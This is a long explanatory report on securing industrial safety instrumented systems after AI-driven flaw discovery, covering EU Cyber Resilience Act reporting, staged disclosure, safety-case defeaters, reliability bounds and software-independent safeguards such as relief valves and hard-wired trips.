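The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security duties for manufacturers of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* lists PLCs among the products the Act covers. The duty to report attacks began on 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

Once a manufacturer has reliable evidence that an attacker is using a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. A final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. The same first two deadlines apply to severe incidents that affect a product's security, but the final report is due within a month. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA,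 the EU's cybersecurity agency, through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, which is now operating. The fine for breaching this duty can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Finding a flaw, however serious, does not trigger the duty to report it. If an AI search found 400 flaws in the reactor's logic solver tomorrow, the manufacturer would not have to report any of them until an attacker used one. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, flaws found through good-faith research should be exempt from mandatory reporting. This keeps thousands of unrepaired flaws out of a central database, but it also means the reporting duty does little about a large wave of discoveries.

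The sources disagree on how far the reporting duty covers older equipment. Addleshaw Goddard, citing the Commission's July 2026 guidance, says that reporting continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* states that the duty applies to older products "if currently available on the EU market", which might leave out a logic solver that the manufacturer no longer sells. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidance is not legally binding.

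The duty to repair flaws covers less of the installed equipment. It lasts only for a product's support period, which must normally be at least five years, or longer for products with a longer expected use, such as industrial control systems. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Solsona Zea and colleagues write that plants are tied to a manufacturer's firmware for 15 to 30 years, so a logic solver installed in 2025 could remain outside the repair duty until the 2040s or later. Until then, the owner depends on the purchase contract. Gilbert + Tobin suggest checking that the contract provides for rapid notice of flaws, help with emergency workarounds and the right to cut off the supplier's remote access.

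### Does the manufacturer's deadline help?

Suppose attackers start using a flaw in the logic solver and the manufacturer finds out on a Monday. The early warning is due on Tuesday and the fuller notification on Thursday. If a patch is ready two months later, the final report is due two weeks after that. Even if the manufacturer meets every reporting deadline, the reactor may wait up to four years for its turnaround.

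The deadline can still help the owner, mainly through the information that comes with it. Manufacturers must inform affected users, although Addleshaw Goddard explains that they do so according to risk and not necessarily in public. If the message names the affected versions and a measure that works without a patch, such as disconnecting the data link, the owner can act the same day. If it only announces that a patch will follow, the owner still won't know what to do about the danger.

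The Act also exempts industrial settings from its requirements for automatic updates where an update could interfere with operations. From December 2027, manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new features where technically feasible. That should shorten the impact analysis, because engineers will not have to assess a redesigned display to repair a flaw.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission publishes final Cyber Resilience Act implementation guidance* (2026) adds that the final guidance makes routine security fixes less likely to create disproportionate compliance work. This is an industry view, but plants also benefit, because a manufacturer that faced new paperwork for every patch would have a reason to issue fewer patches.

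### Staged disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately, and the details become public only after the manufacturer has had time to repair it. Under the Act, manufacturers are expected to have a policy for this. This works well for phones, which can install a patch within days of its release. At a plant, the old firmware may stay in service for years after the details become public.

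A staged version would add a step for hazardous plants. The manufacturer would first tell owners which versions are affected and give them a compensating measure, then publish the patch, and finally the technical details. The Act similarly lets a national response team delay passing on an official report if, for instance, the manufacturer expects to provide a mitigating measure shortly.

Keeping a flaw secret protects plants only for a limited time. If attackers have a 50% chance per year of finding it themselves, the chance is 16% within three months and 75% within two years. Delaying disclosure by a few weeks therefore adds only a modest risk and gives owners time to isolate equipment. If the details were held back until every plant had had its turnaround, attackers would usually find the flaw first, and owners outside the private list would know nothing in the meantime. If attackers are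 already using the flaw, the warning should go to everyone at once.

### Making repairs faster

Plants could also shorten the repair itself. The proposals below build on clauses in existing standards, but no standard sets them out in this form, and safety engineers have good reasons to be wary of them.

Grouping fixes is the easiest option. IEC 61508 already requires an impact analysis to consider other changes made at the same time, so a site could analyse each firmware release once, however many flaws it repairs. If fixes for fifty flaws a year arrive in five releases, the average time to complete a review falls from six months to about eight days, provided that reviewing a release takes no longer than reviewing one flaw. But one bad fix holds up all the others in its release. If each fix has a 2% chance of failing the site's tests, a release with ten fixes passes 82% of the time, and one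 with thirty passes only 55%. A fix for a highest-priority flaw should therefore get its own release.

Sites could extend the idea behind replacement in kind to software by approving some classes of change in advance. A site might then install a patch without a new hazard analysis if the manufacturer certifies that no function, timing or setting has changed, and if a fixed set of tests gives the same results as before. Safety engineers can object that software has no equivalent of an identical spare part, and that the manufacturer might be wrong about what it has changed. The patch that slowed the valve in the earlier example is one that its manufacturer would probably have certified in good faith. Pre-approval is easier to defend for a control room display than for a logic solver, and in either case it should shorten the analysis but not the testing.

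Testing new firmware on a spare logic solver first would reduce the time that the safety function is out of action. The site would buy the spare, load the new firmware together with the plant's own shutdown logic, and test the combination against a simulated reactor. Technicians would then swap the units during a short stop and keep the old one in case they had to reinstall it. The team would still have to test the complete safety function after the swap, because a simulator does not reproduce every sensor and valve. Most small utilities could not afford spares for every controller, but they might share them through a regional contractor.

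AI could help most with regression testing, which means repeating tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. An AI system could write thousands of test cases and run them on both the old and new firmware. Comparing response times would show the increase from 4.8 to 5.4 seconds before anyone installed the patch.

The IEC calls for any tool used to design or assess a safety system to undergo functional safety assessment itself, which is hard to do for an AI model that its developer replaces every few months. A site can avoid much of this difficulty by having the AI propose tests while a conventional test rig measures whether the valve closed in time. A badly chosen test then wastes an hour but cannot by itself get a dangerous patch approved.

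The remaining risk is that the AI fails to propose a necessary test. This risk is greater if the manufacturer used the same model to write the patch, because the model may overlook the same things in both tasks. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition introduces binding minimum levels of independence for verification, validation and assessment. The older text describes such levels in terms of independent people, departments and organisations, and it is unclear how an assessor should apply them to two copies of one model.

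## When newly found flaws undermine a safety case

After a site repairs a batch of flaws, its engineers still have to decide whether their reasons for calling the reactor safe hold up. A safety case sets out those reasons for a stated use in a stated environment. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) lists military systems, offshore oil, rail and nuclear power as fields that require one. Elsewhere it is often optional. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 describes a safety case as one way to show conformity and requires the argument to hold "in the intended operational environment", which includes attackers.

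### A safety case for the shutoff function

A claim is a statement about the system. Evidence is the test results, records and analyses that support the claim, and the argument is the reasoning for why the evidence is enough. For the reactor, the top claim might be that the shutoff function closes the feed valve within five seconds at 85 bar and fails on no more than one demand in a hundred. The argument is that the top claim follows if all six claims in the table are true.

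| Supporting claim | Evidence | What it takes for granted about security |
|---|---|---|
| 85 bar and five seconds are the right limits | Hazard analysis | Pressure rises only by accident, about once a year |
| Worn parts rarely disable the function | Failure records and yearly proof tests | Nothing |
| The firmware has no fault likely to stop the function | SIL development process, certificate, years of use | Nobody looks for the inputs that trigger a fault |
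| The installed logic solver matches the certified one | Delivery papers and version number | Nobody altered it on the way or afterwards |
| Outsiders cannot reach the SIS | Firewall settings and the 2022 risk assessment | The firewall works, and attackers are no more capable than in 2022 |
| All of this will stay true | Proof tests and the modification procedure | Any change that matters happens inside the plant |

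Only the claim about worn parts is independent of the security environment. Bloomfield and colleagues did a similar exercise for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump, and found that a significant portion of its safety case had to deal with security explicitly. They split the top claim into "OK initially" and "OK future". Security strongly affects the claim about the future, because protections weaken as attackers improve. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this may shorten the acceptable life of installed equipment.

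British government advice now takes the same view. *Security-informed safety* (2023), from the National Protective Security Authority, calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it leaves out security. But *Security Informed Safety* (2025), by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, found little guidance on how to structure an argument that covers both safety and security, and aims to provide some.

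### How a flaw becomes a defeater

A defeater is a doubt or new fact that undermines a claim or a step of the argument. If somebody finds that a malformed message freezes the logic solver with the feed valve held open, that is a reason to think the claim about the firmware is false. This is a rebutting defeater, in the terms used by *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024). An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the discovery that the certifier never ran the tests for malformed messages. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the logic solver may have run for ten years without a failure, but this doesn't show what it will do when somebody sends that message on purpose.

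*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a method for AI systems that applies equally well to plants. The team either refutes each defeater (a reason to doubt the safety case) or changes the argument or the system to overcome it. The case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. By that rule, forty newly published software flaws would immediately make a reactor's safety case incomplete.

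*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, says that a system in service should never have an invalid safety argument. A plant that has to wait years for a turnaround to repair flaws can't meet that standard through repairs, but it could prepare a second argument in advance, for running with the SIS disconnected from other networks, and switch to it the same day a flaw invalidates the first.

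Several flaws can amount to a single defeater. If thirty out of forty flaws let an attacker on the SIS network take over the logic solver, they all raise the same doubt, and showing that nobody can reach that network answers all thirty. The safety case then depends heavily on that claim, and a single forgotten modem that gave access to the network would reopen the doubt about all thirty.

A reviewer can also miss a defeater because it belongs to another field. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose safety case could be undermined by a forged software update. Chinese uses one word for both safety and security, so a reviewer who hears of a "safety" problem may check the hazard analysis and never ask how the car verifies its updates.

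### Models that join attacks and faults

Safety engineers draw fault trees to show how component failures combine to cause a hazard, and security specialists draw attack trees to do the same for an attacker's steps. Several research groups now combine the two, and *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025) adds countermeasures to the same diagram.

Software can rebuild such a model quickly. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that starts with a fault tree an expert has drawn by hand. The tool lists the software on the running system, looks up known flaws in a public database of about 272,400 entries, and attaches the relevant attacks to the tree. On a laboratory drone, it found 77 relevant flaws and finished in about 15 minutes. An owner could run a similar tool every night on equipment that can list its own software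 libraries, as a drone's computer can, but many logic solvers can't do this.

*Safety Graph* (Podder, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) adds the plant's response to a fault, such as a diagnostic connection or a maintenance mode, to models of attacks and faults. In a test on a simulated chemical plant, the attack and fault models alone showed no route to the critical failure. Adding the safety response revealed one, because the response itself opened a new way in. A claim that staff will follow the correct procedure after a fault therefore also depends on the security environment.

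Both methods cover only published flaws, although an expert can add others by hand to Pekaric and colleagues' model. The day before the manufacturer announced the forty flaws, either model would have treated the logic solver as sound. Podder and colleagues treat each new disclosure as a new state, which requires another run. Pekaric and colleagues advise using their result only to compare configurations, partly because engineers still dispute whether it makes sense to combine the probabilities of random failure and deliberate attack.

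### What forty flaws do to process evidence and certificates

Evidence from a SIL development process describes how the developers worked. Whether it still supports the claimed SIL depends on what kinds of flaws are among the forty. If some are mistakes that the required reviews and tests should have caught, either the developers didn't follow the process or it works less well than assumed. Both possibilities also cast doubt on the same team's other products.

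Other flaws may be weaknesses that the process never aimed to prevent, such as a command that the device accepts from any sender. In that case, the developers may have followed IEC 61508 perfectly. Their records are still accurate, but they were never evidence that the device could resist an attack.

The problem with a certificate is narrower, because it covers only a particular version of the device. Once flaws in that version are announced, the owner must choose between a certified version with known flaws and a repaired version that the certifier may not have assessed yet. *Security-Informed Safety*, by Bloomfield, Butler and colleagues, applies the approach to small programmable instruments and also notes that safety is a property of the whole system rather than of a device. The certifier of the logic solver, for instance, did not know the size of the reactor's relief valve.

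One five-level scale ranks attackers from someone without access who runs other people's scripts to an expert who can build large test beds and coordinate several attacks. If a certificate stated the attacker level it was based on, owners could tell when it was out of date.

The same paper suggests digital signatures and, where practical, assessing the actual units supplied, so that an owner knows the delivered device matches the one the certifier assessed. It also charts how older cryptographic algorithms lost their strength over the years, as an example of how protections decay. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could weaken this part of a safety case in one day, without any change to the device.

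### What years of use can prove

Engineers call a long record of good service "proven in use". The draft third edition of IEC 61508 allows exemptions from certain requirements for low-complexity systems with dependable field experience. For more complicated software, Bishop and Bloomfield's *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* works out how much a record of use can prove.

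Take a fault that causes failures at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it has stayed hidden through T hours of use is e^(−λT). If users report every failure and the manufacturer fixes the fault at once, only a fault that has stayed hidden can cause trouble later. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after T hours is therefore:

contribution = λ × e^(−λT)

This is small if λ is large, because the fault has almost certainly shown itself already. It is also small if λ is tiny, because the fault hardly ever causes a failure. The worst case is in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λT)e^(−λT), which is zero when λ = 1/T, and putting that value back gives 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. No fault can contribute more than this, so for N faults:

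failure rate ≤ N/(eT)

With 10 faults and 100,000 hours of use, the failure rate is at most 0.000037 an hour, or about one failure every three years. Calculating this bound doesn't require knowing how often each fault causes a failure. The true rate is often lower, because the bound is reached only if all the faults have the same rate. If the rates are spread evenly across five orders of magnitude, the bound is about four times too high.

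One logic solver needs more than eleven years to run for 100,000 hours, but 200 identical ones need only three weeks. The trouble is that a shutoff function spends nearly all of its hours waiting. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, derives the same bound for separate tests, with T as their number. If a demand comes once a year, one reactor has about 11 in that time, and the chance of failure at the next is only sure to be below 0.33. The 200 plants together would have about 2,200 demands, which brings the bound down to 0.0017, within the SIL 2 range. (Proof tests add to the count, but they repeat the same few inputs.)

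The bound also depends on repairing each fault promptly without changing the others. If a fault has to cause three failures before anyone diagnoses it, the bound triples. A patch can also introduce a new fault, whose operating hours count only from when the site installs the patch. Six weeks later, a single new fault could contribute up to 0.00037 failures an hour, ten times the bound for all ten old faults after 100,000 hours. A site that installs new firmware every few months never accumulates many operating hours on its newest code.

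### Why an attacker breaks the bound

The derivation assumes that λ stays constant, meaning that future inputs resemble past ones. Bishop states that the original theory cannot predict reliability after a major change in how people use the software. He gives the example of a small program with two branches of equal length, one of which handled 99% of the cases in testing. If real use divides evenly between them, the bound becomes about 17 times higher. For the reactor's logic solver, a change of that size would raise the bound from 0.000037 failures an hour to 0.00063, or about one failure every nine weeks.

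An attacker makes a bigger change. Bishop's rescaling assumes that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its part of the program runs. Bishop concedes that this assumption can be challenged, because failures could also become more common if harmful inputs did, even if that part ran no more often. An attacker sets the failure rate by choosing how often to send the harmful message.

In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo extend this kind of correction to protection systems whose demands in service differ from those in testing. But the correction requires a description of the new mix of demands, which engineers can't expect to know when an attacker chooses them.

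Long use tends to reveal the flaws that chance triggers often and leave hidden the rare ones, which an attacker could trigger deliberately. A fault that causes a failure every 10,000 hours on average has about one chance in 22,000 of staying hidden for 100,000 hours, while one that chance would trigger once in 10,000 years has a 99.9% chance. Field experience is therefore good evidence that the logic solver won't fail by accident, but almost none that nobody can make it fail.

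### What a batch says about the flaws still hidden

Suppose the safety case assumed 10 faults in the firmware and an AI search finds 40. The assumption was wrong, but it isn't obvious what should replace it, because the firmware may be worse than comparable firmware or may be ordinary firmware that had never been searched thoroughly.

If poor quality explains the flaws, they give reason to doubt only one manufacturer, but if a better search explains them, they give reason to doubt every logic solver that nobody has searched in the same way, including those with no published flaws. A plant that uses a rival's product would then need to revise its safety case as well.

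Running the same search, with the same computing budget, on comparable products would give the most useful data. If it finds about 40 flaws in each, the search has improved, but if it finds only 4 in each, this firmware is poor. The yield over time also helps. A search that finds ten new flaws every week for a month has probably left many behind, while one that finds 28, 9, 2 and 1 is running out of flaws, at least of the kind it can detect.

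Two separate searches allow a rough count of what remains, by a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations:

estimated total = (found by search A × found by search B) / found by both

If one search finds 40 flaws, another finds 30 and they have 12 in common, the estimated total is 100. The searches have found 58 of them, so about 42 remain. If they have 24 in common, the estimated total is 50 and only about 4 remain. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two searches with the same AI model tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate of how many remain too low.

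With 42 faults left, the Bishop and Bloomfield bound after 100,000 hours is about 0.00015 failures an hour, four times the original figure. The firmware is better now that the manufacturer has removed 58 flaws, but the engineers can justify only a weaker claim about it because the earlier claim relied on a bad estimate.

Owners can't collect most of this data. The manufacturer and whoever ran the search have it, so owners would need to ask them for data on the search effort and the overlap along with the list of flaws.

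### Giving evidence an expiry condition

A safety case could state what would make each piece of evidence lapse. The examples below are for the reactor and do not come from a standard.

| Evidence | Lapses when | Who would notice | What the plant does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the logic solver | The manufacturer announces a flaw that could change a safety output | The engineer who reads the manufacturer's notices | Isolates the SIS |
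| Years of use | The site installs new firmware | The engineer who approves the modification | Relies on testing for the new code |
| Firewall settings | A message appears that is not on the expected list | An automatic monitor | Disconnects the data link |
| The 2022 risk assessment | Someone attacks similar equipment, or a new method makes flaws much easier to find | The security manager | Assumes that an attacker can reach the SIS |

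Researchers have proposed parts of this. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for recording a defeater, including who raised it, what risk remains after it has been dealt with, how to monitor it and what should reopen it. The researchers have tried the format on only two case studies.

Monitoring works better for some assumptions than others. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes monitors that detect when a running system departs from what its designers assumed. A monitor at the reactor could check that the data link carries only expected messages, but it could not detect that attackers elsewhere had become more capable.

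Methods from the car industry also need care when applied to plants. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* treats field data as the main reason to revise a safety argument, and a fleet of cars produces such data every day. But a SIS acts about once a year, and the clearest field evidence of a successful attack on one would be an accident.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) adjusts confidence in a safety argument while the system runs. The method was designed for machine-learning components. In a plant, knowing that confidence has fallen from 90% to 80% is useful only if someone has already decided the level at which to isolate the SIS.

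Gohar and colleagues note that systems which update a safety case on preset triggers do not handle changes of context. A list of triggers drawn up in 2022 would probably have included an attack on a similar plant, but not an AI model that finds thousands of flaws in a few weeks. A yearly review would catch some of what the list leaves out.

### Arguing with unknown flaws in mind

A safety case can also allow for flaws that nobody has found. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from the view that an expert can rarely be certain of a dependability claim, so a case should state how confident the expert is. The most cautious way to use that confidence is to assume that the function always fails if the expert is wrong.

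Suppose an expert is 99.5% sure that the shutoff function fails on no more than one demand in 200. The cautious figure is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005, which is just under 0.01 and still within SIL 2. If the forty flaws reduce the expert's confidence to 95%, the figure becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 0.055, and the function drops to SIL 1. Nearly all of the new figure comes from the expert's 5% doubt, and the hardware has not changed.

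This is pessimistic, since a function may work some of the time even if the expert is wrong about it. It also still treats demands as accidental. But it shows how little doubt a high SIL allows, and it gives the engineers a reason to record their confidence before the next batch of flaws arrives.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggested in 2013 that a case should include an explicit claim about resilience to threats beyond those the design allowed for, including unknown ones. For the reactor, the claim might be that the vessel stays below 100 bar even if an attacker controls the logic solver. That claim needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the firmware, such as a relief valve sized for the worst case, because evidence about the firmware can't support it.

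### Does constant revision help?

Some engineers will object that a safety case that changes every month is no longer a commitment. When an executive signs a fixed document, everyone knows who accepted which risk and on what grounds. After an accident at a plant with 30 revisions a year, the company could argue at length about which version applied. Frequent revision also takes engineers away from the plant. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge in their work on instruments that safety justification may not keep pace with security, for both institutional and technical reasons.

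Engineers could log each new defeater as it arrives, but ask for a new signature only when a supporting claim fails or the plant has to run differently. The forty flaws might then produce forty log entries and one signature. The company would keep every signed version of the safety case, along with the defeaters it rejected and why it rejected them.

It is harder to prevent a safety case from becoming mere paperwork. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that engineers sometimes draw a safety case's diagrams only to document decisions they have already made. Gohar and colleagues warn that poor records of defeaters can let people game an audit and project false confidence. Expiry conditions could make this worse, because a manager who must isolate the SIS while a defeater is unresolved has a strong reason to want it refuted quickly.

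*Assurance 2.0*, a 2020 manifesto for reforming safety cases, recommends actively searching for defeaters, including counter-cases for the opposite conclusion, to reduce confirmation bias. AI could write such counter-cases with little effort, but it could also produce hundreds of weak objections that a person has to answer. The person who decides whether a defeater is valid should not also be accountable for lost production.

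An inspector could check whether the revisions are real by asking to see the most recent one that changed how the plant ran. If a site logged forty flaws in a year, refuted every one and changed nothing, it may have been lucky, but the inspector should read some of the refutations.

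## Safeguards that still work when software is compromised

A safety case needs less revision if its most important claims do not depend on firmware. A safeguard is independent of software if it would keep the plant within its limits even if an attacker controlled every programmable device on the site. The attacker must be unable to stop the safeguard from acting or to create conditions it cannot handle.

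The reactor's relief valve meets the first condition, because a spring holds it shut and pressure opens it. It meets the second only if it is large enough. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the valve would have to vent 6 kilograms a second if the feed valve stuck open, and 8 if the cooling failed. Two unrelated failures rarely happen at once, so designers usually size a relief valve for the larger one, and here they would choose a valve that vents 8. But an attacker can cause both together, and the valve would then have to vent about 14, or more if the hotter contents react faster. Iaiani, Tugnoli and colleagues (2021), in *Outage and asset damage triggered by malicious manipulation of the control system*, therefore want designers to add attacks to the cases they use for sizing.

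### What an intruder could still affect

| Safeguard | How it works | What an intruder could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve | Pressure forces it open against a spring | Create more pressure than it can vent, or disable the equipment that treats the vented gas |
| Rupture disc | A thin disc bursts at a set pressure and stays open | Burst it on purpose, or weaken it with repeated pressure swings |
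| Hard-wired trip | A switch or relay cuts the power at a set limit | Falsify the reading, if the sensor is programmable |
| Mechanical overspeed protection | A spinning weight moves outwards and releases a valve that shuts off a turbine's steam | Damage the turbine in some other way |
| Limited inventory | The plant holds too little material for the worst accident | Bring in more, if a computer controls the supply |
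| One-way data link | The hardware carries data in one direction only | Use another connection, or falsify the readings after they arrive |
| Manual operation | A person turns a valve or stops a pump by hand | Mislead that person with false readings |

A hard-wired trip is independent of software only if the signal it acts on is too. Kenexis' *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable* counts even a simple analogue signal as exposed if it comes from an industrial controller, because an attacker who has taken over the controller can send a false value. An engineer therefore has to trace each signal back to the sensor.

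Manual operation has a similar weakness. De Salis warns that operators may rely on displays that an attacker has manipulated to hide the attack. A plain pressure gauge on the reactor vessel, with no connection to the control system, would let someone there check whether the pressure shown on the screen is correct.

### Designing the hazard out

Inherently safer design removes or shrinks a hazard so that the plant needs less protection from it. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) traces the modern idea to the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz, whose lecture "What You Don't Have Can't Leak" followed the 1974 explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England.

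The design team takes one hazard at a time and tries four strategies before it adds any protective device. At the reactor, the team could:

1. Minimise the hazard by keeping less feed near the vessel.
2. Substitute a less reactive chemical.
3. Moderate the conditions by running the reaction cooler or more dilute.
4. Simplify the plant by removing remote controls that nobody needs.

A small feed tank can limit how far an intruder can raise the pressure in a vessel. Suppose every 100 kilograms of unreacted feed can raise the pressure by 5 bar if it reacts without cooling. If the vessel starts at 70 bar with no unreacted feed in it, adding 600 kilograms would take the pressure to the 100 bar limit. An intruder who empties a 400-kilogram tank into the vessel can reach only 90 bar. This protection fails if the intruder can also refill the tank, so each refill should require an operator to open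 a hand valve.

AIChE gives a similar example for distillation. If the heating fluid is never hot enough to overpressure the tower, the tower survives a loss of cooling no matter how far someone opens the heating valve.

These changes can also move a hazard elsewhere or create a new one. A water plant that replaces chlorine gas with bleach is safer for its neighbours, but the factory that makes the bleach may need more chlorine. AIChE also mentions pumps without seals, which avoid seal leaks but can overheat quickly if they run dry.

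### Starting from the worst consequence

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering for existing plants. Its researchers had spent years finding and closing vulnerabilities in energy infrastructure. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) reports that they concluded that nobody could patch every vulnerability and that operators needed "a physical backstop".

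Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, tell the team to assume that the attacker already has access, every password and a good knowledge of the process. The method then has four phases:

1. The team lists events that would do unacceptable harm and discards those that nobody could cause by digital means. It scores the rest on criteria such as safety, duration and cost. One criterion is whether the owner could trust the system again afterwards.
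2. It maps the equipment, people and suppliers behind the worst events and looks for "unverified trust", such as a contractor's laptop that nobody checks.
3. It works out what an attacker would need to know and reach in order to cause each event.
4. It changes the engineering so that the event is no longer possible by digital means. If it can't, it makes the attack harder, easier to detect or easier to recover from.

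Freeman and colleagues call the engineering changes "protections" and everything else "mitigations". In their simplest example, a PLC controls the pump that fills a tank. A separate float switch in the tank cuts the pump's power when the level gets too high, so an attacker who controls the PLC cannot overfill the tank.

The laboratory first tried the method with the utility Florida Power and Light. More recently, it worked with a natural gas company that has thousands of miles of pipeline, and narrowed the concern to a handful of compressor stations and digital assets. Oberhaus calls the Florida trial a success but gives no measurement of the risk before and after, and the account comes from the laboratory itself. By July 2025 the programme had completed just over 35 major engagements and had received more than $40 million in federal funding since 2018. The laboratory also trains owners to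 use the method themselves, which is the more likely route for a small water company.

### Reviewing the reactor's hazard analysis

The Security PHA Review, which Marszal and McGlone (2019), in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, set out as a book, is quicker because it reuses the plant's HAZOP. Kenexis recommends a team with a control engineer, an IT specialist and a process engineer. At the reactor, their answers might look like this:

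| Accident | Could software cause it? | Safeguards | Could an intruder defeat them all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator adds too much catalyst by hand | No | SIS, relief valve | No need to check |
| Feed valve opens too far while cooling works | Yes | SIS, relief valve | No, the relief valve can vent enough |
| Feed valve opens too far and cooling stops | Yes | SIS, relief valve | Yes, the relief valve is too small |
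| Feed tank overfills | Yes | Level alarm, SIS | Yes |
| Contents flow back into the feed line | Yes | SIS, mechanical check valve | No, the check valve has no software |

An intruder could cause every step of two accidents, the overfilled tank and the burst vessel. A float switch would protect against overfilling the tank, and a larger relief valve would protect against bursting the vessel. The owner could instead set a higher target security level, but Kenexis considers level 3 difficult to reach and level 4 almost impossible in industrial systems.

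The team would miss the burst vessel if the HAZOP had never considered a stuck feed valve and a loss of cooling together. Marszal says in Kenexis' podcast that a HAZOP covers basically every combination of random failures that leads to harm. Iaiani and colleagues are less confident, because analysts may have dismissed some combinations as unlikely. Their method starts from the damage and works back to the valves and motors that an intruder would have to manipulate.

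They tried it on the design of an offshore gas compression plant and found 12 combinations of manipulations that could cause damage or an outage. Seven of the 12 involved only one component, although an attacker might also have to disable the safeguards. Results from one plant don't show how common this is elsewhere. For the reactor, it would be sensible to add a short step to Marszal and McGlone's review, in which the team checks, for each pair of failures that the HAZOP treated as unrelated, whether one intruder could cause both.

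### Why more flaws change little

None of the three methods uses the number of known flaws, so every answer in the reactor's table would stay the same if an AI search found hundreds more in the logic solver. The answers would change if somebody connected new equipment, fitted a smaller relief valve or switched to a more reactive feed. The plant's modification procedure should catch these changes because they happen inside the plant.

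More frequent attacks would still raise the risk, because the relief valve sometimes fails. But the owner can reduce that risk by testing the valve or adding another, without knowing which flaws attackers have found.

### Limits of physical safeguards

Cost is the first obstacle at an old plant. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, says good design and layout choices can protect plants from cyberattacks "without a major capital investment", which is plausible when the plant is still being designed. On a working reactor, a larger relief valve might need a wider opening in the vessel, new vent pipes and more capacity to treat the vented gas. That work would have to wait for a planned maintenance shutdown. AIChE acknowledges that improvements are hard to fit into a plant that has run for decades, and advises taking one step at a time.

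Some hazards have no simple mechanical safeguard. Iaiani and colleagues found none against liquid reaching the compressor, or against an attacker who repeatedly starts and stops the turbine. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) gives the example of a reactor cooled by injections of cold hydrogen. If the hydrogen stops, the temperature can rise without limit, so neither a relief valve nor a stronger vessel would help. The existing safeguards are two alarms and one SIS function, and an intruder could defeat all three.

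In one version of the example, the accident could kill one person and the team accepts a target of security level 2. In another, a toxic cloud could kill several people outside the site, which calls for level 4. Marszal's answer is an analogue copy of the SIS function that uses no software. A second temperature sensor feeds an analogue transmitter, and a relay cuts power to the shutoff valve if the signal gets too high.

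However, the copy uses the same shutoff valve as the SIS, so a stuck valve would defeat both. The copy defends well against an intruder but adds much less protection against wear.

Analogue equipment also lacks the self-tests of modern devices. Suppose the reactor's shutoff function is proof-tested yearly and its hidden dangerous failures occur at a rate of 0.000001 per hour. Its probability of failure on demand is then 0.0044. Suppose also that self-tests reveal other dangerous failures at a rate of 0.0000015 per hour. In an analogue version with the same total failure rate, all of these failures would stay hidden until the next proof test. The probability would rise to 0.011, and the function would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Technicians would have to test it about every five months to get back to 0.0044.

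Mechanical devices fail in ordinary ways too. AIChE describes a plant that discovered important relief valves had been installed backwards because the flanges at both ends were identical. The plant changed the flanges so that the valves fitted only one way round.

People lose skills they do not use. An operator who has controlled the reactor from a screen for ten years may not find the right hand valve quickly, or know how far to turn it. Iaiani and colleagues still see some value in procedures, because disabling all of their plant's many alarms, position lights and manual switches would take detailed and current knowledge that they thought only an insider was likely to have. That was reasonable in 2021, but AI now makes it easier for an outsider to understand stolen plant documents. Timed drills with the control room screens off would show whether staff can act fast enough, but not whether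 they would notice that a screen was wrong.

### When a shutdown is the attack

An attacker can stop production by triggering the safeguards rather than defeating them, and this works even on safeguards without software. If the attacker raises the reactor pressure above 85 bar, the SIS stops the feed, and above 95 bar the relief valve vents the contents.

A single shutdown usually only costs money, but it can harm people who depend on what the plant supplies, such as drinking water. Iaiani and colleagues point out that stopping a site's cooling water can damage equipment that was running safely if an attacker also blocks that equipment from shutting down.

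Simultaneous shutdowns are worse than single ones. Suppose a power grid keeps 1,500 megawatts in reserve, enough to replace its largest generating unit. If an attacker trips five 800-megawatt units within a minute, the grid loses 4,000 megawatts. Each unit has reached its safe state, but the grid has to cut off customers or risk a wider collapse.

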